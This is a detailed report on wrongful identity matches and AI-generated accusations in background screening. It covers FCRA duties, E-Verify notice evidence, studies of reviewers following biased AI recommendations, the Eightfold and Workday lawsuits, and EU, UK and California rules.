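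On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures*, along with 66 other guidance documents. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB (2025) relied on the principle that agencies shouldn't use guidance to create new obligations for the public. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal isn't necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing which documents to keep.

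The accuracy duty comes from the statute, so withdrawing the guidance didn't remove it. The appeals court in the Cortez case had upheld a verdict that TransUnion's name-only method breached that duty. When the bureau issued its opinion, its *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching* stressed that this was "not a novel interpretation". The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* also observes that the withdrawal notice doesn't question the content of any of the documents. A vendor that returned to name-only matching because the guidance was withdrawn would be taking a considerable legal risk.

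Another useful standard comes from a settlement between the three nationwide credit agencies and more than thirty state attorneys general. The agencies agreed that public records in credit reports must include a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth. They must also refresh the records at least every 90 days. An institution could adopt similar rules for its own files so that it doesn't act on a charge that a court has since dismissed.

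### How often record checks go wrong

Because very few car buyers are on the OFAC list, most of TransUnion's alerts could be wrong even with a low false-positive rate. The appeals court reported that requiring exact names cut that rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. Even at the lower rate, if one car buyer in 100,000 were on the list and the software caught every one, only about one alert in 500 would be correct. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its matches was correct.

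*The problem with criminal records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024), a small study, compared official state reports on 101 people with two private background checks, only one of which federal law regulates. On the regulated check, 60% of participants had at least one false positive (a reported item that the official record didn't support), and 50% had one on the unregulated check. HR Dive reports that the participants were in New Jersey, and that they described in interviews how they had lost opportunities in work, education and housing because of errors.

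About 90% of the participants had at least one *false negative*, a real item that a private check had missed, so nearly everyone in the sample had a criminal record. Most job applicants don't, so the results don't show that half of all applicants have a false record. The percentages also count people with at least one error, so they don't show what share of individual entries were wrong.

The percentages also don't measure how often a check attached a record to the wrong person, because a false positive can also be a garbled entry about the right one. The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* says the likely main cause of the errors was the way companies' algorithms link records by names, aliases and birth dates. It also lists missing case outcomes among the problems, which can make a dropped charge look like an open one. A measured rate of wrong-person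 matches, for ordinary applicants and for current AI systems, would be more useful to employers than either headline figure. Until someone publishes one, employers have little basis for assuming that the records in a paid report belong to the right person.

An institution can decide in advance what its staff should do when a claim fails one of these checks:

| What the check finds | Next step |
|---|---|
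| Dead link | Look for an archived copy, then search the court file, regulator's notices or official register directly. If nothing turns up, treat the claim as unproved. |
| Page about a namesake | Write down the details that differ, stop using the claim, and report the error to the AI provider or screening vendor. |
| Outdated charge | Find the outcome in the court file and rely on that. If the case is still open, describe it only as a charge. |
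| No record | Check the spelling, any known former names and the choice of court or register. If there is still no record, treat the claim as unproved. |

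## Reviewing the claim and hearing the person before deciding

Organisations that screen people with AI often promise that a human makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. Human review protects an applicant only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the machine. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, can make the review a formality. Asking the person concerned is a separate check that can reveal facts no reviewer has.

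### What reviewers do with AI recommendations

In the 2025 paper *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested human review on 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Four of the candidates were equally well-qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had a résumé written for a different job, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

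Participants did this four times, the first time without AI advice. In the other three rounds they saw recommendations beside the résumés that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves. They based the moderate bias on how three language models ranked similar résumés, and in the severe version they recommended candidates of only one race. Anyone choosing three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group, so the researchers counted how often it was the white one. These are the results for the better-paid jobs:

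| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI recommendations, participants favoured neither group. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its own, and when it was severely biased, they departed from its recommendations only slightly. The pattern was similar for the worse-paid jobs, where participants followed the severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time.

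Doubting the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor still moved about 45 percentage points towards non-white candidates for the better-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant seem to have resisted the kind of bias they already knew about. They moved 4 points on average when severe bias followed a familiar stereotype, but 49 points when it contradicted one.

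Taking an implicit association test before looking at the résumés may have reduced the effect. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. According to the university's summary, bias dropped 13% among participants who took it first. The paper supports a weaker claim, because the test's overall effect differed significantly between the two kinds of job, but none of the direct comparisons was significant. An employer shouldn't rely on such a test to correct bias in its reviews.

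The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers follow AI recommendations, but less direct evidence about false accusations. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and there was no false statement to catch. Participants also couldn't look anything up. A recruiter who reads that an applicant has a fraud conviction can check the claim, but may also find it more alarming than a recommendation. The researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough. Their paper still advises keeping people in the process because they can be flexible and accountable.

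A study of professional recruiters was more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could review the list and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, or only search. The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. The ratio was 0.813 for recruiters who only searched and 0.854 for those who also used the list. It would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top recommendations.

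The recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job looked, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. The ratio also measures gender balance and doesn't show whether anyone caught a false statement. But when recruiters used both methods, the candidates they took from the AI's list had a ratio of only 0.791, compared with 0.876 for those they found by searching afterwards. The improvement over working alone therefore came from the searching. Participants in the American experiment could look only at five résumés, which may be one reason they followed the AI so closely.

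AI output can also improve a decision when it contains new evidence. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments with an AI system that interviewed applicants for technical jobs and rated their skills. In the first, they randomly divided 1,108 applicants who had completed the interview between two groups of recruiters. One group saw the interview report and the résumé, and the other saw only the résumé. A hiring manager then held the last interview with each finalist without knowing which group had picked them. About 46% of the finalists picked with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others. The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

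The second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one junior job, found a 20-point gap, but it was statistically weak until the researchers adjusted for differences between candidates. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Two of the paper's four authors are also affiliated with micro1, which developed the system. Even so, the report might help, because about 21% of the applicants who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no proficiency in it when questioned. The recruiters learned from the applicants' own answers, which a summary of web pages doesn't contain.

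### What makes a review effective

People who design reviews commonly recommend that reviewers judge the case before seeing the AI output, have enough time, access to sources and authority to overrule the system, and log each time they overrule it. In these studies, only access to more evidence has experimental support, which comes from the randomised comparison of recruiters with and without interview reports.

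Further evidence comes from E-Verify, the online system US employers use to check whether new hires may legally work. When its automatic search of immigration records fails, government staff search other databases before the system reports a mismatch to the employer. Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), an official study by a research company, used a model rather than an experiment to estimate that this review raised the share of final rejections that were correct from 58% to 90% in the cases it covered. The staff had little discretion and had to refer "common sense" exceptions to a supervisor, so most of the gain probably came from looking up more records.

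Reviewers don't always use the sources they have. The interview reports in the recruitment experiments included a link to the video and full transcript, but recruiters rarely opened it. Employers using E-Verify are supposed to compare the name it returns with the name on the worker's form. According to Westat, they asked for a second look in only 7% of the cases where the names differed. It would help to make reviewers write down which record they opened and which details in it matched the subject.

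The evidence about time is only suggestive. Every participant in the résumé experiment had four minutes, so it could not show whether more time helps. At Jobindex, the ratio rose from 0.687 among the candidates unaided recruiters saw in their results to 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention is the likely reason, but nobody randomly gave some recruiters more time than others.

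None of these studies tested whether it helps reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Wilson and colleagues always showed the recommendations beside the résumés, and the Jobindex recruiters got their best results when they looked at the AI's list first. Judging first is still sensible for accusations, because a written first judgement is harder to abandon without noticing. For example, a second reviewer could compare the court record with the applicant's details before reading the AI summary.

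A reviewer needs the authority to overrule the AI, because without it they can only delay its decision. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models didn't always choose the plainly better-qualified of two candidates, although newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. But people also make mistakes when they overrule machines. Aka and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hoffman and others in which managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who left sooner than the algorithm's choices would have. A reviewer should therefore be free to overrule an AI claim, but should have to point to the fact that justifies doing so.

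Logging overrides is only a recommendation in these studies, but a log can reveal a review that isn't working. In the earlier fraud-check example, 99 of the tool's 194 flags were false. A reviewer who overruled only three flags would miss at least 96 of the false ones. Reviewers should have to log a reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for overruling it, because otherwise agreeing is less work.

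### Evidence from E-Verify

Asking the applicant is a separate check because she knows things that even a careful reviewer may not, such as that she changed her name or that a court confused her with her sister. E-Verify provides unusually good evidence about this kind of check because it has handled millions of cases and the government has published evaluations of it.

An employer enters details from a new worker's form, and E-Verify compares them with Social Security and immigration records. If the details don't match, the system issues a *tentative nonconfirmation*. The employer must tell the worker, who can contest it with the agency that keeps the record. If the mismatch remains, the system issues a *final nonconfirmation*, and the worker usually loses the job.

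Westat studied 8.2 million E-Verify cases from fiscal year 2009. Of the workers whom the system eventually confirmed, 0.3% had first received a mismatch. The rate was 0.2% for US citizens, 0.7% for permanent residents and 4.2% for other noncitizens with permission to work. USCIS, the immigration agency that runs E-Verify, objects to calling these mismatches errors in its *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*, because the records did differ.

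Final results were wrong more often. Westat estimated that 6% of them went to people who were entitled to work. Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019) puts the total at about 189,000, which makes roughly 11,000 wrong final results. (The agency's summary gives slightly different totals, which would imply 15,000.)

By a rough estimate from these figures, about a third of the workers who received a wrong mismatch also ended up with a wrong final result. If E-Verify confirmed about 8 million workers, and 0.3% of them had first received a mismatch, then about 24,000 cleared one. Another 11,000 or so were entitled to work but never cleared theirs. The American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* reports a worse outcome from an earlier Westat evaluation, in which 0.3% of workers corrected a wrong mismatch and 0.5% didn't. The council campaigns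 for immigrants, but it was quoting the government's evaluators.

Many of these workers got a wrong final result because nobody had properly told them about the mismatch. Westat estimated that if employers had told every authorised worker about the mismatch and how to contest it, 99% of final results would have been correct instead of 94%. That would have reduced the 11,000 wrong results to about 2,000. The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that in 2009 workers could learn of a mismatch only from their employer.

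How often employers failed to tell workers is harder to establish. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted that USCIS couldn't monitor this because the conversations take place privately at work. At the time of GAO's review, around 2010, workers who lost their jobs because an employer had ignored the rules had no remedy under federal law. USCIS's *Summary of Findings of the E-Verify User Survey* reports that 91% of employers surveyed in 2010 said they always gave written notice, and 11% said they restricted a worker's assignments before the matter was settled, which the rules forbid. The true figures are probably worse, since employers were describing their own compliance to the agency that supervises it.

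More recently, in the 2017 fiscal year, E-Verify issued 383,390 mismatches in about 34.9 million cases, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Error Rates in E-Verify*. More than 320,000 of these were never contested or remained unresolved for other reasons. Workers contested 52,280 successfully and 3,485 unsuccessfully, so they won about 94% of the contests that reached a result. However, people are much more likely to contest a mismatch when they know it is wrong.

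Some of those workers weren't allowed to work and left. In Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify User Survey* (2014), 64% of employers that had received mismatches said workers at least sometimes quit instead of contesting them. Other workers may not have received or understood the notice. An institution that treats silence as an admission will therefore badly misjudge some people.

E-Verify's error rates don't show how often AI claims are wrong, because E-Verify checks databases rather than summarizing web pages, and an official agency can correct the record behind each mismatch. Its lessons about notice still apply, because they depend on how employers and workers behave. Of the Social Security name mismatches that workers cleared, 94% involved a changed name or a mistake in the original registration, which the worker could easily explain but the employer could not have guessed. Someone who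 shares a name with a convicted fraudster is in much the same position as those workers.

Westat recommended that the government notify workers directly, as well as through employers, and the agency then developed email notices for workers who provide an email address. A screening vendor could similarly send its report to the applicant and the employer at the same time. This would help most when the employer has already decided and sees no reason to call the applicant.

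### How to hear the subject

US law requires employers to notify applicants before acting on some background reports, and Colorado gives people certain rights to correction and human review. An institution without such a duty can still hold a simple hearing, such as a phone call and a follow-up email. No trial has compared ways of hearing someone about an AI claim, so the procedure below is practical advice that draws on the E-Verify evidence.

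The subject needs to know exactly what the claim is. An innocent person can't answer a message like "We found something concerning online." The institution should send the saved AI output, the pages it cites, and any court or regulator's record it has found. It should also explain what decision depends on the reply, who will read it, and by when. It can withhold a complainant's name as long as the subject still knows what the accusation is. It should send the message only to the subject, to protect privacy and because sending it to anyone else could count as publishing a defamatory statement.

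It's better for the institution to ask the applicant for identifying details before revealing the ones in the record. If it first says that the convicted man was born on 4 May 1979, a dishonest applicant knows which date to deny. The institution can ask for the applicant's date of birth and, if necessary, to see a document that confirms it. It should collect no more than it needs, and it has no reason to keep a copy of a passport if looking at the passport was enough.

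A bare denial is weak evidence, because guilty people deny accusations too. A reply is useful when it contains something the institution can check and a guilty person would find hard to produce, such as a different date of birth or a letter from the court saying it dismissed the charge. These details come from outside the web pages the AI system used, so they are an independent check. If the institution has found no record, the person shouldn't have to prove that nothing happened.

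How long to wait depends on what the subject has to find. A question about a date of birth needs only a phone call. If the subject has to look for papers, five working days seems a reasonable starting point, and longer if a court or agency is slow. Official records can also lag behind events, as Westat found in some immigration databases, where delays ran to several weeks. It recommended provisionally authorising workers whose arrival records the system couldn't find, then checking again later. An employer could do the same for an applicant whose licence renewal hasn't yet reached the public register.

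Before treating silence as a refusal to answer, the institution should make sure the message arrived. It could try a second channel, such as a phone call after an email, and offer help to someone who doesn't read the language well.

The person who hears the reply should be able to reverse the decision, not just pass it on. If possible, they shouldn't be the person who first believed the claim. In a small organisation, this might be a board member or a colleague from another department.

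Someone also has to record the person's answer and check the file again just before any refusal. In 2009, workers successfully contested 7,700 mismatches through the Social Security Administration. In 60% of those cases, the agency's staff hadn't logged the contest in the system meant for it, and the mismatch cleared only because E-Verify ran an automatic check before issuing a final result. Without that check, thousands of people might have lost their jobs even though they had successfully contested the mismatch.

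If tracing the claim has already shown that it is about someone else with the same name, the reviewer has nothing left to ask the subject. Telling the subject about the error is still worthwhile, since they may be losing other work because of the same summary.

### When waiting seems slow or dangerous

Giving the person notice is often quicker than people expect, though employers and organisers may object that they don't have time. In the 2010 survey, 80% of employers said they told workers about an E-Verify mismatch within a day. The chief who cancelled MacIsaac's concert had to contact him anyway, so asking him about the convictions would have added only the time for him to answer and for somebody to check his answer.

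The objection is stronger when the claim concerns safety. A club that learns of a possible conviction for harming children can't let a new coach start work while he looks for documents to answer the claim. But it can postpone his start, or pay him to stay at home if he has already begun. For those few days, this protects the children as well as refusing him would, and the club can still keep him if the claim turns out to be wrong.

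A rough calculation shows when a short suspension is better than an immediate refusal. Suppose the claim against the coach has a 49% chance of being true, as with the fraud flags in the earlier example. Suppose also that wrongly refusing him does 10 units of harm, letting a dangerous man start does 1,000, and a three-day delay does 1.

- Refusing him now has an expected harm of 5.1 units (0.51 × 10).
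- Letting him start has an expected harm of 490 units (0.49 × 1,000).
- Suspending him costs 1 unit, plus the expected harm of any mistake that remains after the checks.

Suspension is clearly best if three days are enough to settle who he is. If the checks wouldn't help settle the question, suspension only postpones the same choice. If the institution had already matched a full date of birth and a court record, and the claim had a 95% chance of being true, refusing him would have an expected harm of only 0.5 units. A three-day delay would then do more harm than it prevented, but a telephone call would still take little effort. These numbers are invented, but an institution can make the same comparison with its own rough estimates.

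Suspension can do harm too. A worker without pay may have to take another job, and a supplier may lose a season's orders while a buyer decides. The institution should therefore set an end date, because an open-ended suspension amounts to a refusal that nobody has to justify. It should also pay the person where it can, and tell colleagues only that the start date has moved.

In a few cases, warning the subject can be dangerous. A dishonest supplier might destroy invoices, or a violent employee might threaten the person who complained. The institution can first secure the documents and protect the complainant, then hear the subject while the suspension is in force. In many countries, the law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them for suspected money laundering. The bank then has to rely on its own checks of the record and the customer's identity, which makes a careful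 second reviewer more important.

At a venue door, staff may have only a minute to decide, but two of them can at least compare the visitor's face with the stored photograph before turning anyone away. A concert leaves more time, but suspending a performer until after the concert date amounts to cancelling. The organiser has to finish the hearing before then, even if there is only time for one call and an hour reading the cited articles. If the claim is still unproved when time runs out, the organiser may be able to reduce the risk without cancelling, for example by making sure that a performer accused of harming children is never alone with a child.

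## Employment decisions

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US employer that wants to reject an applicant because of a background report must first show the applicant the report. Congress passed the Act in 1970 to regulate companies that compile files on people. It covers only some suppliers of information, and it is unclear whether it covers companies whose AI scores applicants.

### The duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

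Kistler and Bhaumik's 2026 lawsuit over AI scoring, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, recounts the concerns in Congress behind the Act. The bill's sponsor described one company with files on 45 million people, which included neighbours' gossip about their drinking and adultery. A Senate report warned that a person who doesn't know they lost a job because of a report on them "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him".

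The Act's definitions determine who has duties under it. A *consumer reporting agency* is a company that, usually for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply consumer reports to others. A *consumer report* is an agency's communication about matters such as a person's character, reputation or "mode of living" that someone uses or expects to use to decide on credit, insurance or a job. Each definition depends on the other, so a false sentence about a fraud conviction is a consumer report if a background-check company sells it to an employer, but not if a neighbour passes it on.

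Suppose Maria Lopez applies for a bookkeeping job in a state with no stricter rules of its own, and the employer's screening vendor confuses her with another Maria Lopez.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | The employer tells Lopez, in a separate document, that it may order a background report. She agrees in writing. | Disclosure and authorisation |
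| 17 September | The vendor reports a fraud conviction from 2019. | The vendor needs reasonable procedures for accuracy. Because the record is public and damaging, it must also either tell Lopez it is reporting it or have strict procedures for keeping such records complete and up to date. |
| 18 September | The employer sends Lopez the report and a summary of her rights. | Notice before adverse action |
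| 21 September | Lopez tells the employer and the vendor that her date of birth is different. | The vendor normally has 30 days to investigate, until 21 October. |
| 28 September | The employer rejects her. It gives her the vendor's contact details and says that the vendor didn't make the decision. | Final notice, which must also mention her rights to dispute the report and to get a free copy within 60 days |
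| 9 October | The vendor finds that the conviction belongs to the other Lopez. | Correction of the file and written notice of the result |

The Act doesn't set a waiting period between the two notices. Employers commonly allow five working days, as this one did. Lopez was right, and the vendor corrected its file well before the deadline, but the employer had rejected her 11 days before the correction. The Act doesn't require an employer to hold a job open during a dispute or to check the record itself. This employer has probably complied with the law, although it could have avoided the mistake by comparing the two dates of birth on 21 September.

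The error alone doesn't make the vendor liable either. Lopez would have to show that the vendor's procedures were unreasonable. That should be fairly easy if the vendor matched her by name alone, but harder if the court file contained the wrong date of birth. She can recover her actual losses if the vendor was careless. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that a wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000, which can quickly become a large total in a class action. Lopez wouldn't have to prove a financial loss to receive these damages.

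### When a recruiter asks a chatbot

Now suppose that instead of ordering a report, the recruiter types Lopez's name into a public chatbot, reads about the fraud conviction, and moves on to the next candidate. Probably none of the duties in the table applies. The employer needs her permission only to obtain a consumer report, and has to send her a copy only if it used one. The chatbot's answer isn't a consumer report unless the company behind it is a consumer reporting agency. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot can reasonably deny that it gathers information to supply reports to employers.

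A US appeals court took a similar view of a research database in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019). A Georgia state agency had rejected a job applicant after a search of Thomson Reuters' CLEAR database wrongly showed a theft conviction. The court held that a company is a reporting agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports, and Thomson Reuters had made its customers agree not to use CLEAR for purposes such as hiring.

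The contrary argument is that AI providers know that recruiters look people up. The Act covers companies that "evaluate" information as well as those that collect it, and it can cover a communication that someone expects an employer to use. A disclaimer doesn't always protect the supplier. In 2012 the people-search website Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act. Spokeo had marketed its profiles to recruiters, and changing its terms to say that it wasn't a reporting agency didn't prevent the case.

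However, Spokeo had sought business from recruiters, which the provider of a general chatbot usually hasn't done. Under current law, the chatbot provider has the better argument. A company that sold an AI agent specifically for researching job candidates would be in a very different position.

Applicants therefore have less protection when the information is less reliable. Lopez is entitled to notice if the employer pays a vendor that has a legal duty of accuracy, but probably not if it relies on a free summary from a company with no such duty. Extending the Act to chatbots wouldn't entirely solve the problem. A vendor can delete a false record from its file, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there may be no file on Lopez to correct.

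Some state laws apply even when an employer does its own research. In California, an employer that looks up an applicant's public records itself, such as records of arrests, convictions or lawsuits, must generally give the applicant a copy within seven days. That rule could apply if the recruiter followed the chatbot's links to a court file and used it. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The state withdrew its draft rules on what the notice must contain. A general notice about AI wouldn't help Lopez much, because it wouldn't tell her about the fraud conviction.

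### Eightfold and the scoring of applicants

Eightfold AI, a California company, sells software that helps employers, including Microsoft and PayPal, rank job applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company on 20 January 2026 on behalf of themselves and other applicants. They allege that Eightfold combines applications with data from other sources, such as social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". According to the complaint, employers often discard low-scoring applications before a person has read them. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert".

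Kistler and Bhaumik claim that these scores are consumer reports, and that Eightfold broke the Act by supplying them without the required disclosures or a way for applicants to see and correct them. They don't have to prove that the scores were biased or wrong. The words "personal characteristics" in the Act's definition seem broad enough to cover a prediction of how well someone will do in a job. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the claim gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and employment dates, to judging a candidate's qualities.

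Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's July brief, in which Eightfold maintained that it is a software company, doesn't compile files on applicants from outside sources and doesn't sell reports. Eightfold described the FCRA as "a lasting solution" but "to a different problem".

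Eightfold can also rely on *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a 2019 decision by the appeals court that covers California. Two homeowners had trouble refinancing because the mortgage company's software wrongly indicated a past foreclosure. The court held that the company wasn't a reporting agency, because it supplied a tool that lenders used to make their own evaluations. The comparison is close if Eightfold's software only sorts what applicants send to each employer, but much weaker if Eightfold adds its own information about them, so the case may depend heavily on which it does. The complaint quotes Eightfold's marketing, which describes a model built with the profiles of more than a billion people, but training a model on those profiles isn't the same as adding outside facts about Kistler to her application.

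The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once supported the plaintiffs' view. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) describes October 2024 guidance in which the bureau said that the Act often governs reports and scores that employers obtain from third parties for hiring. The complaint quotes a more specific passage, in which the bureau said that a developer could be assembling or evaluating information if its scores drew on public data or data from other employers. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with its opinion on name-only matching. The court can still read the statute that way, but the plaintiffs can no longer cite that reading as the regulator's current position.

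The TechTarget opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, rather than courts, should decide whether developers of such tools have these duties. This is a reasonable policy argument, since compliance could mean notifying a great many people, but a judge still has to decide whether the wording of the 1970 Act covers what Eightfold does.

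Eightfold moved the case to a federal court in California and asked it to dismiss the claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green.

If the plaintiffs win, employers that buy such scores will have duties too. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) discusses what the Act would require of vendors and employers. An employer would have to send an applicant her score before rejecting her because of it. She might then find that the system had listed the wrong employer or missed a qualification, and she could dispute the error. It would be harder to dispute how much weight the model gave a two-year career gap, because that is a judgement, not a fact.

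Winning might not bring the plaintiffs much money for past violations. A million applicants could in theory receive $100 million to $1 billion in total, at $100 to $1,000 each, but only if the violations were wilful. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't act wilfully if it follows a mistaken but objectively reasonable reading of an unclear part of the Act. Eightfold could convincingly argue that its reading was reasonable, given the decision about mortgage software.

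### Workday and discrimination

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to thousands of employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system, all without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

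Workday replied that it wasn't Mobley's prospective employer. But US discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to continue on that basis. *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2024) describes the decision as a sign that vendors of AI screening software may be liable. Rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's job, so Workday can be an employer's agent if the employer hands that job to Workday's software. A spreadsheet vendor is in a different position because its product only applies the rules the employer enters.

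In May 2025 the judge gave the age claim preliminary approval to proceed as a *collective action*, which other people can join by opting in. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025) explains that she found the applicants similar enough because they all challenged the same practice, using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that applicants can't bring *disparate impact* claims under federal age discrimination law. These claims challenge a practice that disproportionately harms a group, even if nobody intends it to.

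On 22 June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, even for applicants outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, ran and controlled its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. She also allowed one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that the tools can treat signs of medical leave as a reason to screen someone out. She dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim and struck out a theory about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added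 both without permission.

The June decision is a fair warning about legal risk, and Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, says personnel managers can't ignore it. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, as Bussing (2026) points out about the March order in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Bussing sums up that order's effect as "not much, carry on". By September the two sides were exchanging evidence, and no court had found that the tools discriminated against anyone.

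Mobley's case is about discrimination, so winning it wouldn't necessarily help someone whom an AI system confuses with a criminal. If a tool falsely attributes convictions to people of every race and age at the same rate, it harms them without giving them a discrimination claim. A tool can also disproportionately reject older applicants even when its facts about every applicant are accurate. Both problems occur together when errors are more common for one group, as name-matching errors probably are for Hispanic applicants. Lopez could then have both an accuracy claim and a discrimination claim, but she would need data about many other applicants to prove discrimination.

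### Duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended for recruiting, evaluating candidates or deciding on promotion and dismissal as *high-risk*. An employer using one will have to have trained people with real authority oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell candidates about its use. A candidate significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

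The AI Act has a gap similar to the FCRA's, because its categories depend on what the provider intended the system to do. A recruiter's question to a general chatbot may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. But an employer that sets up a general chatbot to evaluate candidates may count as the provider of a high-risk system, which brings much heavier duties. EU data-protection law covers more cases. Candidates can ask an employer for the personal data it holds about them and have false data corrected, even if the data came from a chatbot. But rejected candidates who aren't told about the AI summary have little reason to ask.

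People in the UK have similar rights of access and correction. Under UK data-protection law, an employer that makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell them, let them respond and challenge the decision, and have a person intervene if they ask. Employers also need a specific legal ground to process information about criminal convictions, so a manager shouldn't casually paste an accusation from a chatbot into a personnel file.

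British unfair dismissal law protects employees but not job applicants. Employees currently need two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, and will need six months' service from 1 January 2027. If an employer dismisses someone for misconduct, a tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the accusation, had reasonable grounds for believing it, and had investigated reasonably. An employer that dismissed a bookkeeper because of an AI summary without opening the summary's links would probably fail that test. But a dismissal can be fair even if the accusation later proves false, as long as the investigation was reasonable at the time.

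California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026) explains that they apply the state's discrimination law to AI tools for recruiting, hiring, promotion and discipline. Agencies and courts may consider whether an employer tested a tool for bias. Separate state privacy regulations start on 1 January 2027 and cover technology that replaces human decision-making. According to Epstein Becker Green, employers will have to give people more information about the technology and let them opt out, or document why an exception applies. Neither set of rules directly requires an employer to check whether a damaging statement is true.

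Another California law, the Fair Chance Act, is more useful for someone in Lopez's position. Most employers there can't ask about an applicant's convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. If they then want to withdraw the offer because of a conviction, they must assess how it relates to the job, tell the applicant which conviction it is, and give the applicant at least five working days to reply. These steps apply even if a recruiter got the information from a chatbot.

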